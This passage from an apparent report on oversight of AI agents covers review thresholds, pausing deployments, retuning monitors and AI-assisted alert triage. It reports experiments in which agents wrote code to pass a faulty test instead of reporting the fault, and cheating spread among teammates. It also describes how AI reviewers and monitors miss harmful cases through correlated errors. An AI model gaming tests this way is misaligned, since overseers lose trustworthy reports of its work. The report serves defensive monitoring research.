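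OpenAI has used both measures. It paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. It restored limited access after adding evaluations, monitoring of whole trajectories and more user control. After the Hugging Face breach, many workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In both cases, work could resume only after a specific repair, which is safer than resuming when the review queue gets shorter.

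### Following up a confirmed case

When reviewers confirm a harmful trajectory, the best cases to read next may be those of agents that saw it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, that tested how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

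In one experiment by Vaid, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat labeled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

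Under the first split, the last high-scoring case that staff read has a 0.9% chance of being harmful. Even if harm spread only a tenth as readily as in these networks, a neighbor's trajectory would have about a 4% chance of being harmful and would be better to read. Reading six neighbors for each of the 3.3 cases confirmed in a month takes about 20 reviews. Staff can keep following contacts outward until the yield drops below that of the weakest alerts. They should leave harmful cases found this way out of any estimate of missed harm.

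The same agent's later work is the first priority for review. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

Other agents may copy a cheat even after a reviewer rejects it. In an experiment by Vaid, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record also cheated. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabeled, compared with 82% if it labeled the cheat as accepted.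 A lab should therefore warn other agents quickly and consider removing the harmful work from anything the agents share, although Vaid did not test removal.

Real agents may spread harm less than this, because all the agents in a network faced the same faulty test and so the same temptation. The spread may also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds signs that unwanted behavior spread among agents in real incidents, but its evidence doesn't show how strongly. For example, the agents that found one message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

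### When to tune again

Kumar and colleagues found that a new agent model needs a new threshold. A new monitor also needs one, because its scores may mean something different. Running the old and new monitors together for a month lets staff read the cases where the two give different results.

New tools and tasks change what normal work looks like, and even a small change in instructions can affect how agents behave. In one of Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated, while 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading one added sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. A lab that moves agents from working alone to working in teams should therefore treat the move as a new deployment.

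After any of these changes, the operator can return to the first split for three months. It should also rerun the planted cases through the monitor and collect new harmless trajectories to certify the false-alarm rate.

### AI-assisted first review

An AI reviewer that reads alerts before people do could let a lab use a much lower threshold. OpenAI's monitoring already includes one, but how well such a reviewer works depends heavily on its design. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 computer security alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Depending on which of five common approaches they used, the agents dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

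The agents often closed an alert because a search returned no records. Asking an agent to review its own decisions made them worse. One such method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones. In the team's own system, a separate agent challenges each proposed decision and a third agent judges the dispute. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attacks and sent 18.4% of alerts to people.

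If these rates carried over to the lower threshold in the invented month, that system would reduce about 10,000 alerts to roughly 130 and keep nearly all eight harmful trajectories. Reviewers would catch about 6.2 of the eight, compared with 4.0 when they read the top 500 alerts unaided. With the best of the five common approaches, at most 4.8 would reach reviewers, who would catch 3.8, slightly fewer than they would unaided. The comparison is optimistic because two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and attacks made up 18% of the sample but only 0.08% of alerts in the invented month.

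The AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the monitor. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges err together. Ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

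*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar errors. Using a monitor and a reviewer from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. But in the comparison by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between those from the same company. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open one gave much more independent errors.

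If an AI reviewer shares the monitor's errors and reads alerts, it will tend to repeat the monitor's false alarms and save people less work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found only small gains from chaining two kinds of judge whose errors were correlated. If the AI reads the below-threshold sample, it will tend to clear harmful trajectories that the monitor missed, so people should read that sample and the random one themselves.

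The operator can measure the overlap in the two systems' errors by giving both the same planted cases. If each misses 50 of 250 and their errors are independent, they should have about 10 misses in common. If they have 40 in common, the second system adds little as a check on the first.

People should also check some of the alerts that the AI dismisses. But a random sample of 100 would rarely distinguish a good AI reviewer from a bad one, because the roughly 9,900 dismissed alerts would contain only about 0.2 harmful trajectories with the good reviewer and three with the bad one. Fifty planted alerts would show the difference, since the better system would dismiss one or two of them and the best of the common approaches would dismiss about 20.
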